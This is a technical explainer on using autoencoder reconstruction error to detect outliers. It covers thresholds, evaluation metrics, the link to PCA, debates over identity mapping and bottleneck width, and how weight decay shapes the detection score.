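# Autoencoder reconstruction error as an outlier detector, and the balance between underfitting and overfitting

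## How reconstruction error becomes an outlier score

Outlier detection is the search for inputs that do not belong with the rest of a dataset, such as a fraudulent card payment or the vibration of a machine about to fail. Labelled outliers are scarce and seldom cover all the ways in which things go wrong, so most methods build a model of ordinary data and score each new input by how badly it fits. One such model is the autoencoder, a neural network that learns to copy its input after compressing it into a small internal code. The usual score is the reconstruction error, the distance between the input and the copy. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) placed autoencoders among the most widely adopted deep methods for the task, probably because they have a long history and easy standard variants.

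An inlier is an input from the distribution that the training data should represent, and an outlier is any other input. Researchers also call outliers anomalies, novelties or out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Some draw fine distinctions between these terms, but Ruff and colleagues point out that the detection methods are essentially the same.

### Encoder, code and decoder

An autoencoder consists of two functions. The encoder f turns an input x into a code z = f(x), a short list of numbers. The decoder g turns the code into a copy g(z) that is the same size as the input. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 values, and its code might have 64. The number of values in the code is called the latent dimension, or the width of the bottleneck.

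For a single input, the reconstruction error is most often the squared distance

e(x) = ‖x − g(f(x))‖²

and the training loss is the average of e(x) over the training data. Gradient descent adjusts the weights of encoder and decoder together to bring that average down. Many papers also divide by the number of values in the input, which gives the mean squared error. That changes the scale of the scores but not their order.

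Distances other than squared error are possible. *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* (Yoon, Noh and Park, 2021) lists the sum of absolute differences and a structural similarity measure for images. *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (Michelucci, 2022) adds binary cross-entropy, which suits inputs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The choice of distance determines what counts as a bad copy. Squared pixel distance weights every pixel equally, so a small scratch on a large, otherwise well-copied image adds very little to the score.

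Without some restriction, a network with enough capacity can learn the identity mapping, which returns every input unchanged. The reconstruction error is then zero for every input, so it cannot be used to rank them as outliers. The most common safeguard is the bottleneck. It is one form of regularisation, which is anything that limits how flexibly the model can fit the data.

### The detection rule and its threshold

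The rule for detection is short: flag x as an outlier when e(x) > τ, where τ is a threshold.

In a simple example from 2022, Michelucci trained an autoencoder with a 64-value code on 60,000 images of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), then added one picture of a shoe to 10,000 test digits and computed the error for each of the 10,001 images. The shoe had the largest error, 0.062. The second largest, 0.022, came from a digit that could be a 4 or an unfinished 9. Any threshold τ between those two values flags only the shoe. But Michelucci could locate the gap because the shoe was already known to be there. In practice, someone has to choose τ without knowing what the outliers look like or how large their errors will be.

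The standard solution uses only inliers, some of which are held out of training. The threshold τ is the (1 − α) quantile of their reconstruction errors, where α is the tolerable share of inliers flagged by mistake. With 1,000 held-out inliers and α = 0.05, τ goes just below the 50th largest error. The inliers have to be held out because a network usually reconstructs its training inputs a little better than new ones. A threshold based on training errors would be too low and would flag more than the intended share of new inliers.

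A false positive is an inlier above the threshold, and a false negative is an outlier at or below it. The quantile controls the rate of false positives as long as new inliers resemble the held-out ones. It does not control the rate of false negatives, which depends on the reconstruction errors of outliers, because those errors were not used to set τ. Lowering τ catches more outliers but also produces more false positives. Ruff and colleagues suggest that this trade-off is worthwhile in medical diagnosis or fraud detection, where a miss has serious consequences, but not in monitoring systems that process large volumes of data.

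When α is very small, the threshold is hard to set reliably. With 1,000 held-out inliers, α = 0.001 makes the threshold depend on the one or two largest errors, and another sample of inliers could give a very different value. With larger α, most flagged inputs can be false alarms, because outliers are rare. Suppose 10,000 inputs contain 50 outliers, and a detector with α = 0.05 catches 40 of them. It also flags about 500 inliers, so only about 7% of the inputs it flags are outliers.

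### The geometric reading

The usual explanation for why a poor reconstruction indicates an outlier is geometric. *Anomaly detection with partitioning overfitting autoencoder ensembles* (Lorbeer and Botler, 2020) explains that high-dimensional data tend to lie near a surface of much lower dimension. For example, almost every combination of values for 784 pixels looks like static, and images of handwritten digits occupy only a thin region of that space. Moving within that region changes features such as the slant of a stroke or whether a loop is closed.

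Feed every possible code to the decoder and its outputs trace out a surface of this kind, S, the learned manifold. Its dimension is at most the latent dimension. If training has gone well, S runs close to the inliers, and a natural outlier score for x would be its distance to S, meaning the distance to the nearest point on the surface:

d(x, S) = inf ‖x − s‖, over all points s in S.

Finding the point of S nearest to x requires searching a curved surface. The autoencoder avoids this search by encoding x as one code and decoding that code to one point of S. The distance from x to that point then replaces d(x, S).

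Lorbeer and Botler call this an approximation. The copy is a point of S, so it cannot be closer to x than the nearest point of S is. The unsquared reconstruction error is therefore an upper bound on the distance, and the two are equal only when the encoder selects the nearest point. A small error proves that x lies close to the learned manifold, but a large one may mean either that x is far from it or only that the encoder selected a poor point.

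For example, suppose the inliers are points in the plane on the line y = x. The encoder maps each point (x, y) to the single number t = (x + y)/2, and the decoder maps t to the point (t, t). This projects every point onto the line, so inliers are reproduced with zero error. The point (3, 1), which is off the line, gets the code 2 and the reconstruction (2, 2), with a squared error of (3 − 2)² + (1 − 2)² = 2. Since (2, 2) is the nearest point on the line, this error is the squared distance from (3, 1) to the line.

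If the encoder instead reads off the first coordinate, t = x, and the decoder stays the same, every inlier is still reconstructed perfectly, because both coordinates are equal on the line. But (3, 1) is now reconstructed as (3, 3), with a squared error of 4. The outlier's score has doubled, even though the learned manifold is the same. When the inliers lie exactly on the line, the training loss is zero for both encoders, so training does not favor either one.

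### Linear autoencoders and principal component analysis

The projection in this example is the simplest case of principal component analysis (PCA), a technique much older than the autoencoder. PCA subtracts the mean from the data, then finds the flat subspace of a chosen dimension that minimises the total squared distance to the data. Its reconstruction error is the standard baseline for the autoencoder's.

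An autoencoder whose layers are all linear finds the same subspace as principal component analysis. Bourlard and Kamp analysed this case in 1988 using the singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation. They also found that, with one narrow hidden layer and a linear output, making the hidden units nonlinear does not reduce the lowest achievable squared error. In *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, Baldi and Hornik (1989) showed that the linear autoencoder's training loss has only one minimum, the orthogonal projection onto the span of the first p eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix, where p is the latent dimension. All other critical points are saddles, so there are no inferior local minima.

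In a trained linear network, only the overall map from input to copy is unique. Doubling the code and halving the decoder's weights leaves the copy unchanged, and the weights need not be the principal components themselves. Baldi and Hornik note that the error for a new input is exactly its distance to the subspace, so the upper bound is an equality in this case.

Their theorem assumes an invertible covariance matrix, meaning that the data vary at least a little in every direction. Inliers exactly on a line break that assumption, so the encoder t = x could tie with the projection. If the inliers are instead scattered slightly and evenly around the line, the projection's average squared error is half that of t = x. Nonlinear autoencoders with several layers have no comparable guarantee that the encoder will choose the nearest point.

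### The detection assumption

Using reconstruction error as an outlier score rests on two premises:

1. The autoencoder copies inliers well.
2. The autoencoder copies outliers badly.

Training only pushes the autoencoder to reconstruct inliers well. The loss is an average over the training data, and when those data are all inliers, no term in it rewards poor reconstruction of anything. Yoon and colleagues contrast this with probability models, where the density must integrate to one, so raising it around the training data lowers it somewhere else. Reconstruction error has no such constraint and can fall everywhere at once. In the extreme case, the autoencoder learns the identity mapping and reconstructs every input perfectly, including outliers.

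Outliers should reconstruct poorly because the code has limited capacity. To copy inliers through a narrow bottleneck, the network has to exploit their regularities, such as neighbouring pixels in a pen stroke going dark together. An input without those regularities should lose whatever the code has no room for. This expectation is reasonable, but the effect is a by-product of compression that training does not check, and it sometimes fails. In 2021, Yoon and colleagues showed that an autoencoder trained on digits could not copy a shirt but did copy an all-black image. They call this outlier reconstruction, the copying of an outlier with an error as low as an inlier's. In *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, Bouman and Heskes (2025) conclude that the assumption does not hold in general, and prove that even PCA copies some points perfectly at any distance from the data. If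 PCA projects onto the line y = x, for example, the point (100, 100) has zero error even if every inlier lies near the origin.

### Clean and contaminated training

So far the training data have contained inliers only. This is clean training. In contaminated training the data are unlabelled and already include some outliers. Ruff and colleagues write the contaminated distribution as a mixture,

P = (1 − η) P⁺ + η P⁻,

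where P⁺ is the distribution of inliers, P⁻ that of outliers, and η the contamination rate. The vocabulary in the literature is a trap. Bouman and Heskes call clean training "semi-supervised" and contaminated training "unsupervised". Ruff and colleagues find this use of "semi-supervised" confusing and keep the word for datasets in which some examples carry labels. They add that data known with confidence to be clean are rather rare in practice.

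Outliers in the training data weaken the method because the training loss includes their reconstruction error, which pushes the network to reconstruct them well too. This is tolerable under Michelucci's assumption that outliers are so few that they hardly influence what the network learns. Michelucci gives the example of card fraud, which makes up roughly 0.1% of transactions.

Contaminated held-out data also make the threshold less reliable. If 20 of 1,000 held-out inputs are outliers and the autoencoder gives those 20 the largest errors, a threshold at the 99th percentile still passes half of them as normal, because only 10 inputs lie above it. People working with contaminated data therefore often set no threshold in advance, and instead sort the inputs by error and inspect them from the largest down.

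### Measuring the ranking

Most experiments also evaluate the ranking, using labels withheld until testing. The most common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of outliers caught against the share of inliers flagged as the threshold moves. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen outlier scores above a randomly chosen inlier, with ties counting half. A value of 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means that outliers tend to have smaller errors than inliers.

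Average precision emphasizes the top of the ranking. It is calculated by going down the ranking from the highest score, recording at each outlier the fraction of inputs so far that are outliers, and averaging those fractions. If ten inputs include two outliers, ranked first and fourth, the fractions are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75. The AUROC is 0.875, because the outlier scores higher in 14 of the 16 pairs of one outlier and one inlier. A random ranking has an average precision close to the share of outliers in the data, whereas its AUROC is about 0.5.

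AUROC and average precision can differ greatly when outliers are rare. In the earlier example of 10,000 inputs with 50 outliers, if 500 inliers score above all of the outliers and the remaining inliers score below them, the AUROC is 0.95, which looks excellent, but the average precision is about 0.05. Anyone working down the list would check 500 false alarms before reaching a real outlier. Neither measure tests the choice of τ, so a detector with a perfect AUROC still fails if its threshold is in the wrong place.

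### Early work

Using reconstruction error to detect outliers goes back at least to Japkowicz, Myers and Gluck (1995), in *A Novelty Detection Approach to Classification*. Their system, Hippo, learned to reconstruct examples of one class only, and classified new cases by whether the reconstruction succeeded. A 2001 follow-up, *Supervised Versus Unsupervised Binary-Learning by Feedforward Neural Networks*, gives the reasoning: if the network generalises to a new case, the case belongs to the class; otherwise it does not. On two of the three real-world problems tested in 1995, this approach was more accurate than a comparable network trained on both classes, and on the third it was equally accurate.

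Hawkins, He and colleagues believed their 2002 paper, *Outlier Detection Using Replicator Neural Networks*, was the first to propose such networks for outlier detection, although it came seven years after Hippo. Unlike Hippo's, their training data included outliers. The network had three hidden layers, and each of the three units in the middle layer could take only four levels, which left 64 possible codes. They applied it to 703,066 records of network connections, of which 3,377 (about 0.5%) were intrusions, with a separate network for each of five groups of services. The best results were for web traffic, where the 1% of records with the largest errors contained all 2,211 intrusions. However, about 61% of the records in that top 1% were ordinary traffic, and the networks used four attributes that earlier researchers had picked out of 41 as the most important. On a breast cancer dataset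 thinned to 39 malignant cases among 483, 30 of the 40 cases with the largest errors were malignant.

Sakurada and Yairi (2014) later compared nonlinear autoencoders with linear PCA in *Anomaly Detection Using Autoencoders with Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*, using spacecraft telemetry and simulated data from the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaotic motion. The autoencoders detected subtle outliers that linear PCA missed.

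## Underfitting, overfitting and the width of the bottleneck

A nonlinear autoencoder is flexible enough to catch outliers that linear PCA misses, but the same flexibility can let the learned manifold reach the outliers, which shrinks their reconstruction errors too. Lorbeer and Botler describe this as a choice of stiffness, where the surface should bend enough to reach the bulk of the data but not so easily that it also reaches isolated points.

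In outlier detection, underfitting and overfitting both lower the AUROC because they make reconstruction error worse at ranking outliers above inliers. An autoencoder underfits when it reconstructs inliers so poorly that their errors are as high as those of outliers. It overfits when its flexibility lets it reconstruct outliers as well as inliers, or makes it reconstruct new inliers as poorly as outliers. Elsewhere in machine learning, underfitting and overfitting describe how large the loss is on training data and new data.

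### Three curves and six points

Suppose five inliers lie on the parabola y = x², at (−2, 4), (−1, 1), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4), and one outlier lies at (0.5, 2.5). A curve stands in for the learned manifold, and the vertical distance from a point to the curve stands in for the reconstruction error. This is simpler than a real autoencoder, which must reproduce both x and y. The table gives the errors for three curves: a flat line at the mean height of the six points (about 2.08), the parabola itself, and the degree-five polynomial that passes through all six points.

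| Point | Flat line | Parabola | Degree five |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 4) | 1.92 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | 1.08 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 2.08 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1.08 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 4) | 1.92 | 0 | 0 |
| Outlier (0.5, 2.5) | 0.42 | 2.25 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The flat line underfits. The outlier lies near the average height, so it has the lowest error and ranks last instead of first. The parabola ranks the outlier first. The degree-five polynomial has zero error at every point, so the points can't be ranked.

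The mean squared error over the six points is 2.37 for the flat line, 0.84 for the parabola and 0 for the polynomial. Choosing the curve with the lowest loss would therefore select the polynomial, which has zero error on every point, including the outlier, and so cannot detect it. A slightly different parabola also detects the outlier. If the parabola is fitted to all six points by least squares, the outlier pulls the curve upwards but still has an error of 1.56, compared with at most 0.70 for any inlier.

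Lorbeer and Botler drew a similar contrast with real autoencoders in 2020. They made four small two-dimensional datasets, each with inliers along a sine curve and three outliers elsewhere. They trained one autoencoder with regularisation and one without on each dataset, outliers included, and flagged the three points with the largest errors for each autoencoder. The regularised autoencoder was too stiff to follow the sine curve in any dataset, and it flagged three inliers instead of the three outliers. The unregularised one followed the curve much better, but in the fourth dataset it also bent towards the outliers, which again led to false detections.

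Lorbeer and Botler associate a stiff model with false positives and a flexible one with false negatives, but this depends on how the threshold is set. If the rule flags a fixed number of points, every inlier it flags takes the place of an outlier, so false positives and false negatives increase together. If the threshold τ is a quantile of the errors of held-out inliers, the false positive rate stays near α even for a bad model. Underfitting then causes false negatives too, because large errors on inliers raise τ and outliers fall below it.

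### Three failures called overfitting

Researchers use "overfitting" for three different failures, and the degree-five polynomial shows all of them. Written out, it is

y = x² + 1.6x(x² − 1)(x² − 4).

The simplest failure is reproducing outliers that were in the training data, which can happen only when that data is contaminated. The polynomial passes through (0.5, 2.5) because that was one of the six points it was fitted to.

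A flexible model can also copy outliers that were not in its training data. At x = 1.5 the polynomial has the value −3, so a new point at (1.5, −3) has zero error, although it is 5.25 below the parabola. Training on clean data does not prevent this, because the learned manifold can extend into regions without training data.

Overfitting can also mean memorisation, its usual sense in machine learning, where the model reconstructs its training inliers much better than new ones. The point (1.5, 2.25) lies exactly on the parabola, so it is an inlier, but its error under the polynomial is 5.25, larger than any error in the table. Memorisation matters less when the model scores the same inputs it was trained on, which is the case Lorbeer and Botler study.

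The standard check for overfitting is the validation loss, the average error on data held out of training. If those data are all inliers, a validation loss that stays high or starts to rise while the training loss keeps falling is a sign of memorisation. But it does not measure how well the model copies outliers, whether from the training data or new ones, because the average includes none. The identity mapping, for example, has a validation loss of zero but an AUROC of 0.5. The validation loss is even less reliable when the held-out data contain hidden outliers, because a model can then lower its loss by copying them.

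### The dispute over the identity mapping

A falling training loss hid this kind of failure in an experiment by You, Cui and colleagues (2022), reported in *A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection*. They used MVTec-AD, a set of industrial inspection photographs in 15 categories. A fixed, pretrained network turned each photograph into a grid of feature vectors, and the reconstruction networks learned to copy those features instead of the pixels. They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a transformer, each on all 15 categories at once, and measured the AUROC every ten epochs using labelled defects that would not be available in practice. The AUROC of all three networks peaked and then fell sharply while the training loss kept shrinking, though the transformer's AUROC fell much less than the others'.

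They then repeated the experiment with a separate fully connected network for each category, and this time the AUROC kept rising as the loss fell. The shared network had smaller reconstruction errors than the separate ones, but it was much worse at detection.

You et al. blame the identity mapping, which they call an "identical shortcut". They argue that learning what normal items look like in 15 categories is hard, and that copying the input is an easier way to reduce the loss. In an analysis they call rough, they consider a single fully connected layer y = xw + b, where w is a square matrix as wide as the features. Training can drive w towards the identity matrix and b towards zero, and the layer then copies defects as well as normal features. A convolutional layer can do the same. They say the transformer is less prone to copying because its output depends on query vectors learned from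 normal samples. Without those vectors, its detection AUROC dropped from 0.876 to 0.695.

Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024), in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, call this explanation erroneous because it ignores the latent dimension. They consider an autoencoder whose code has d values, with a layer of D features immediately before the code and another immediately after it. According to their Proposition 1, this network cannot learn the identity mapping if d < D/2.

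The proof first reduces the problem to the bottleneck: the decoder cannot restore information that the code has lost, so an identity mapping would require the bottleneck to pass on its D features unchanged. With linear layers, that means

W⁽¹⁾W⁽²⁾ = I,

where W⁽¹⁾ has D rows and d columns, W⁽²⁾ has d rows and D columns, and I is the D × D identity matrix. This is a system of D² equations in 2Dd unknown weights. Cai and colleagues argue that a solution requires at least as many unknowns as equations, which gives d ≥ D/2.

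The conclusion is true, but counting equations does not prove it. If the right-hand side were the zero matrix instead of I, the count would be the same, but setting all the weights to zero would solve the system for every d.

The rank of a matrix, the number of independent directions in its output, gives a proper proof and a stronger result. A product of matrices cannot have a higher rank than either factor, so W⁽¹⁾W⁽²⁾ has rank at most d. The identity matrix has rank D, so the product cannot be the identity for any d below D, not only for d below D/2. With D = 4 and d = 3, for example, there are 16 equations and 24 unknowns, so counting them does not rule out an identity, but comparing ranks does. *Interpreting learning dynamics of autoencoders* (2026) concludes that in linear models the latent dimension caps the number of independent linear features the network can reconstruct.

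Real autoencoders are not linear. In the network that Cai and colleagues tested, batch normalisation and a nonlinear activation follow the bottleneck layers, so their matrix equation does not describe it. Tang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ShortcutBreaker*, extend the rank argument to such networks with calculus. If g(f(x)) = x for every x, differentiating both sides gives

J_g(f(x)) · J_f(x) = I,

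where J_f and J_g are the matrices of partial derivatives of the encoder and the decoder. The product on the left has rank at most equal to the latent dimension, so the equation fails whenever the code is narrower than the input. This covers any differentiable encoder and decoder.

By the rank argument, the whole network of Cai and colleagues cannot be an identity on all images, whatever the value of d, because its convolutional layers reduce the 64 × 64 = 4,096 pixels to 1,024 features before the bottleneck. Cai and colleagues observed that errors on chest X-rays stopped falling once d passed 512, which is D/2, and took this as support for their proposition. But D/2 has no special role in the rank argument, and the errors would also level off if 512 values were enough for everything the network could learn about chest X-rays. Even with wider codes, training inliers had the smallest errors,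 new inliers larger ones and abnormal scans the largest, so the network showed some memorisation but had not become an identity.

### Why ruling out the identity is not enough

Cai and colleagues are right that a narrow bottleneck excludes the identity mapping. But the networks of You and colleagues also had bottlenecks, and their AUROC still fell. A linear layer reduced each feature vector from 272 values to 256 before reconstruction, and the convolutional network reduced it further to 128, so none of these networks could implement the identity mapping.

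The rank argument rules out an exact copy of every possible input, but a network can still copy many outliers. Suppose the inliers are points in three-dimensional space on the line x = y, z = 0, and a linear autoencoder has a code of two values. Its learned manifold is a plane, and it can reconstruct every inlier perfectly if that plane contains the line. If training happens to settle on the plane z = 0, the outlier (3, 1, 0) also has zero error, even though the network has rank 2 and so is not an identity. A code of one value would have fitted the inliers just as well without copying that outlier.

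Approximate copying is possible even with a single code value. A curve that runs back and forth across a unit square in parallel lines 0.01 apart passes within 0.005 of every point in the square, so an encoder that always found the nearest point on the curve would allow almost perfect copying. It would have to give very different codes to neighbouring inputs on either side of the midline between two adjacent lines, which a network can only do with very steep slopes. Training is unlikely to produce such an extreme case, but the example shows that the number of code values is only one part of a model's flexibility. In the sine-curve datasets, the learned manifold was a curve in both columns of the comparison, and only the regularisation differed.

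Conversely, a network without a bottleneck does not necessarily learn the identity function. Yong and Brintrup (2022), in *Do autoencoders need a bottleneck for anomaly detection?*, removed the bottleneck either by making the code at least as wide as the input or by adding skip connections, which pass values from encoder layers straight to decoder layers. With photographs of objects and animals (CIFAR) as inliers and photographs of house numbers (SVHN) as outliers, skip connections raised the AUROC of an ordinary autoencoder from 0.686 to 0.816. With pictures of clothing as inliers and handwritten digits as outliers, they lowered it from 0.986 to 0.912.

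Widening the code made little difference in the CIFAR experiment (0.692 instead of 0.686). This was a weak test because the image encoder had a layer of only 100 units just before the code, so a bottleneck remained however wide the code was. The eight tabular datasets provide a fairer test, since the layers before the code were four times as wide as the input. On these datasets, wide codes reached an average AUROC of 0.833, compared with 0.819 for narrow ones. Yong and Brintrup suggest that the network's nonlinearity, the optimiser and the prior on the weights are enough to keep the network from learning the identity function.

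Later experiments with larger networks were less reassuring. Tang and colleagues trained a network without a bottleneck to reconstruct the features of 30 kinds of industrial object. Its training loss was almost zero, and its average scores were 0.024 for normal images and 0.029 for abnormal ones. They describe this as identity mapping, but an exact identity could not have achieved the network's AUROC of about 0.85. A gap this small is enough to rank abnormal images above normal ones if it is consistent.

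*Quasi-Binarized Autoencoders* (Hanaoka, Nakao and colleagues, 2026) reports a more serious drop in detection performance on seven medical datasets. The network had skip connections and passed 32,768 values to the decoder, twice the number of pixels in a 128 by 128 image. The mean AUROC was 0.805 when the information those values could carry was limited, but 0.590 when there was practically no limit.

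These results suggest that the problem is real but that "identical shortcut" is a misleading name for it. A network can copy well enough to reproduce the outliers that matter without being an identity function. You and colleagues' comparison of shared and separate networks fits this. A network that has to reproduce normal items from 15 categories must copy more kinds of variation, which leaves fewer in which a defect would stand out.

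### How much information the code should hold

Cai and colleagues saw their autoencoders reconstruct some abnormal regions even where Proposition 1 ruled out the identity function. Their Proposition 2 therefore addresses what a code should contain, using two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(X) measures the average information needed to specify X, and the mutual information I(X; Z) measures how much of that information Z provides.

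They treat an abnormal scan as a healthy scan with a lesion added, Xₐ = Xₙ + δ. An ideal autoencoder would return the healthy scan Xₙ in both cases, so that the error would consist of the lesion alone. For a code Z, this requires

I(Xₙ; Z) = H(Xₙ) and I(Xₐ; Z) = H(Xₙ).

The left-hand equation requires the code of a healthy scan to contain all the information in that scan, because the decoder cannot add what is missing. The right-hand one requires the code of an abnormal scan to contain exactly the same amount of information, so the code cannot also describe the lesion.

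Ordinary training works towards the left-hand equation only. A code with more capacity than normal data needs can also satisfy that equation, but the extra capacity can carry information about the lesion. Cai and colleagues therefore recommend reducing the entropy of the code until it matches that of the normal data. Below that level, the network underfits because the code can no longer describe a healthy scan.

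This gives a good reason to expect the best code to be neither very wide nor very narrow, but it does not locate the best width, because Cai and colleagues never measured H(Xₙ). A code with the right amount of information may also contain the wrong information. If an autoencoder copies every healthy scan perfectly and uses all its codes to do so, it must give a scan with a lesion the code of some healthy scan, but not necessarily that of the same patient's scan without the lesion. The error would still be large enough to flag the image, but it would not necessarily show where the lesion is.

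### Experiments that vary the latent dimension

Cai and colleagues (2024) tested the proposition by training on clean data and varying the latent dimension from 128 down to 1. They used two datasets of chest X-rays (RSNA and VinDr-CXR) and two of brain MRI slices (Brain Tumor and BraTS2021). *MedIAnomaly* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of medical outlier detection, extended the experiment to retinal photographs (LAG), skin lesions (ISIC2018) and microscope images of tissue (Camelyon16). The table shows the AUROC for each latent dimension d.

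| Dataset | 128 | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSNA | 0.605 | 0.607 | 0.628 | 0.675 | 0.694 | **0.729** | 0.675 | 0.665 |
| VinDr-CXR | 0.486 | 0.490 | 0.525 | 0.564 | 0.574 | **0.613** | 0.605 | 0.594 |
| Brain Tumor | 0.865 | 0.868 | **0.871** | 0.859 | 0.841 | 0.708 | 0.473 | 0.366 |
| BraTS2021 | 0.805 | 0.813 | 0.821 | **0.826** | 0.810 | 0.794 | 0.772 | 0.728 |
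| LAG | 0.760 | 0.735 | 0.751 | 0.790 | 0.808 | **0.833** | 0.813 | 0.684 |
| ISIC2018 | **0.758** | 0.754 | 0.755 | 0.745 | 0.745 | 0.678 | 0.640 | 0.610 |
| Camelyon16 | 0.301 | 0.317 | 0.346 | **0.368** | 0.361 | 0.345 | 0.345 | 0.339 |

On RSNA the AUROC rises from 0.605 at dimension 128 to a peak of 0.729 at dimension 4, then falls to 0.665 at dimension 1. It also peaks at dimension 4 on the other chest X-ray dataset and on the retinal photographs. Four numbers cannot describe a chest X-ray in any detail, so the best detector here reconstructs images rather poorly.

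On the Brain Tumor scans, by contrast, the AUROC barely changes between dimensions 128 and 16, peaking at 0.871 at 32, and then falls to 0.366 at dimension 1. That is well below chance, as with the flat line in the polynomial example. Brightness may explain the reversal. *MedIAnomaly* reports an AUROC of 0.804 from scoring these images by darkness alone, with no autoencoder, so the scans with tumours tend to be darker. When a network copies every scan badly, a dark scan is likely to have a smaller squared error than a bright one.

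Cai and colleagues attribute the wider optimal bottleneck for brain scans to the scans' greater information content, since healthy brains vary and the slices come from different depths. This is plausible, but they did not measure H(Xₙ), so the main evidence for it is the best width itself.

Choosing the best width also depended on labelled outliers, a weakness the 2024 paper acknowledges. This affects its comparison with other methods. On RSNA, the autoencoder with a hand-picked dimension of 4 scored 0.729, compared with 0.696 for MemAE, an autoencoder with a memory of normal patterns. But MemAE kept the default dimension of 16, at which the plain autoencoder scored only 0.675.

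The pattern does not hold on every dataset added in *MedIAnomaly*. On ISIC2018, the AUROC is highest with the widest code. Its outliers are entirely different types of skin lesion, whereas an abnormal X-ray is mostly a normal X-ray with a local change. Cai and colleagues suggest that a wider code improves the reconstruction of inliers, while such distant outliers remain hard to reconstruct. Camelyon16 also has outliers of a different type, but its AUROC stays below 0.37 at every width, so outliers tend to have lower reconstruction errors than inliers whatever the latent dimension.

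Two experiments in particle physics from 2025 also found that wider codes can improve reconstruction but harm detection. *Anomaly detection with spiking neural networks for LHC physics* (2025) compared latent dimensions of 4, 8 and 12, training five models for each. The loss fell as the code widened, but the ordinary autoencoder generally became worse at detecting outliers, and its results varied more between models. Autoencoders built from spiking neurons, which transmit signals as pulses, handled the wider codes better.

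*Enhancing anomaly detection with topology-aware autoencoders* (2025) offers an unusually clear explanation, because the geometry of the simulated collisions is known. In the idealised case, ordinary collisions lie on a four-dimensional surface and the outliers on a five-dimensional one. Codes with more than four values gave the lowest reconstruction error but worse detection, since even one extra value lets the code describe the outliers too, at least locally. In few applications are the inliers known this exactly.

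Wide codes do not harm detection in some other networks. *Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data* (2026) varied the width from 5 to 300 on three tabular datasets. The AUROC levelled off well before 200 and did not fall at larger widths. Inlier errors fell as the code widened, but outlier errors stayed high, which the paper attributes to the way its interval-based units clip values. Extra width is harmless if something else prevents the network from reconstructing outliers well.

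Hanaoka and colleagues reach the same view from information theory. In principle, even one code value can carry unlimited information, because a real number can have endlessly many digits. The latent dimension is therefore only an indirect measure of how much information the decoder receives. They limit the number of bits instead, by restricting each code value to the range from 0 to 1 and adding random noise. At one noise level, their 32,768 values carry at most about 65,000 bits, half of the 131,072 bits in an uncompressed 128 by 128 greyscale image. With the noise added, this code worked for outlier detection, even though it is far too wide by the usual standards. The best noise level differed between datasets, but performance changed little close to the optimum.

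## How regularisation smooths the learned manifold

Hanaoka and colleagues kept a very wide code and limited the network with noise instead. Noise, like several other forms of regularisation, makes the reconstruction less sensitive to changes in the input without changing the latent dimension. The reconstruction is r(x) = g(f(x)), and its Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of r at x, so moving the input by a small step δ moves the reconstruction by about J(x)δ. For the identity mapping, J(x) is the identity matrix I everywhere. A bottleneck caps the rank of J(x), whereas weight decay, added noise and similar methods shrink J(x) itself.

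Fumero, Moschella and colleagues (2025) argue in *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models* that the common variants of the autoencoder all make the network contractive near its training data, meaning that it maps neighbouring inputs to reconstructions that are closer together than the inputs were. A detector needs contraction in the directions that lead away from the inliers, so that the reconstruction loses whatever makes an outlier unusual. Contraction along the learned manifold is harmful because it distorts the reconstructions of inliers.

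### Weight decay

Weight decay adds the sum of the squared weights, times a constant λ, to the training loss. In a linear autoencoder its effect on the score has an exact formula. Let W₁ be the encoder matrix and W₂ the decoder matrix, and let the data have mean zero. The loss is

(1/n) Σ ‖xᵢ − W₂W₁xᵢ‖² + λ(‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²).

Consider a single principal direction, along which the inliers have variance v. If the encoder multiplies this coordinate by a and the decoder multiplies it by b, the copy is c = ab times the input, and the direction contributes v(1 − c)² + λ(a² + b²) to the loss. For a given c, the penalty is smallest when a = b, where it equals 2λc. That leaves v(1 − c)² + 2λc to minimise, and setting the derivative to zero gives

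c = 1 − λ/v.

If v is below λ, this value would be negative, so the minimum is at c = 0 and the network drops the direction completely.

*Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) proves the result for full matrices, where a code of d values keeps at most the d strongest directions. The paper sums the loss over the n examples instead of averaging it, so its formula has n times the variance in place of v.

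Suppose λ = 1 and the inliers have variance 100 in one direction and 2 in another, so the copying factors are 0.99 and 0.5. An outlier four standard deviations out in the high-variance direction is 40 units from the mean. Its copy is at 39.6, so its squared error is 0.4² = 0.16. An ordinary inlier one standard deviation out in the low-variance direction is 1.41 units from the mean and its copy is at half that distance, so its squared error is 0.5. The inlier is therefore wrongly ranked as more anomalous than the outlier. If the inliers are Gaussian, about 58% of them have a larger error than this outlier. The outlier would have to be more than seven standard deviations out for its error to exceed 0.5.

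An input k standard deviations from the mean along a direction with variance v has a squared error of k²λ²/v if the autoencoder copies that direction, and k²v if it drops it. For a given k, the error is largest when v = λ. The score is therefore most sensitive to directions with variance near λ, and barely sensitive to the directions in which the inliers vary most.

Both inputs lie on the learned manifold, because the decoder can still produce every point in the plane of the two directions. Their errors therefore come entirely from shrinkage, not from distance to the manifold. For outliers far out on the manifold, shrinkage is an improvement on plain PCA, which reconstructs them perfectly at any distance. With weight decay, their error at least grows as they move farther out.

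For inliers on the line y = x, weight decay also favours the encoder that projects onto the line over the one that reads off the first coordinate, though both fit the inliers equally well. Kunin and colleagues proved that, with weight decay, the encoder and decoder matrices are transposes of each other at every critical point, which rules out reading off one coordinate. The squared weights sum to at least 2 for the projection and at least 2.83 for the other encoder.

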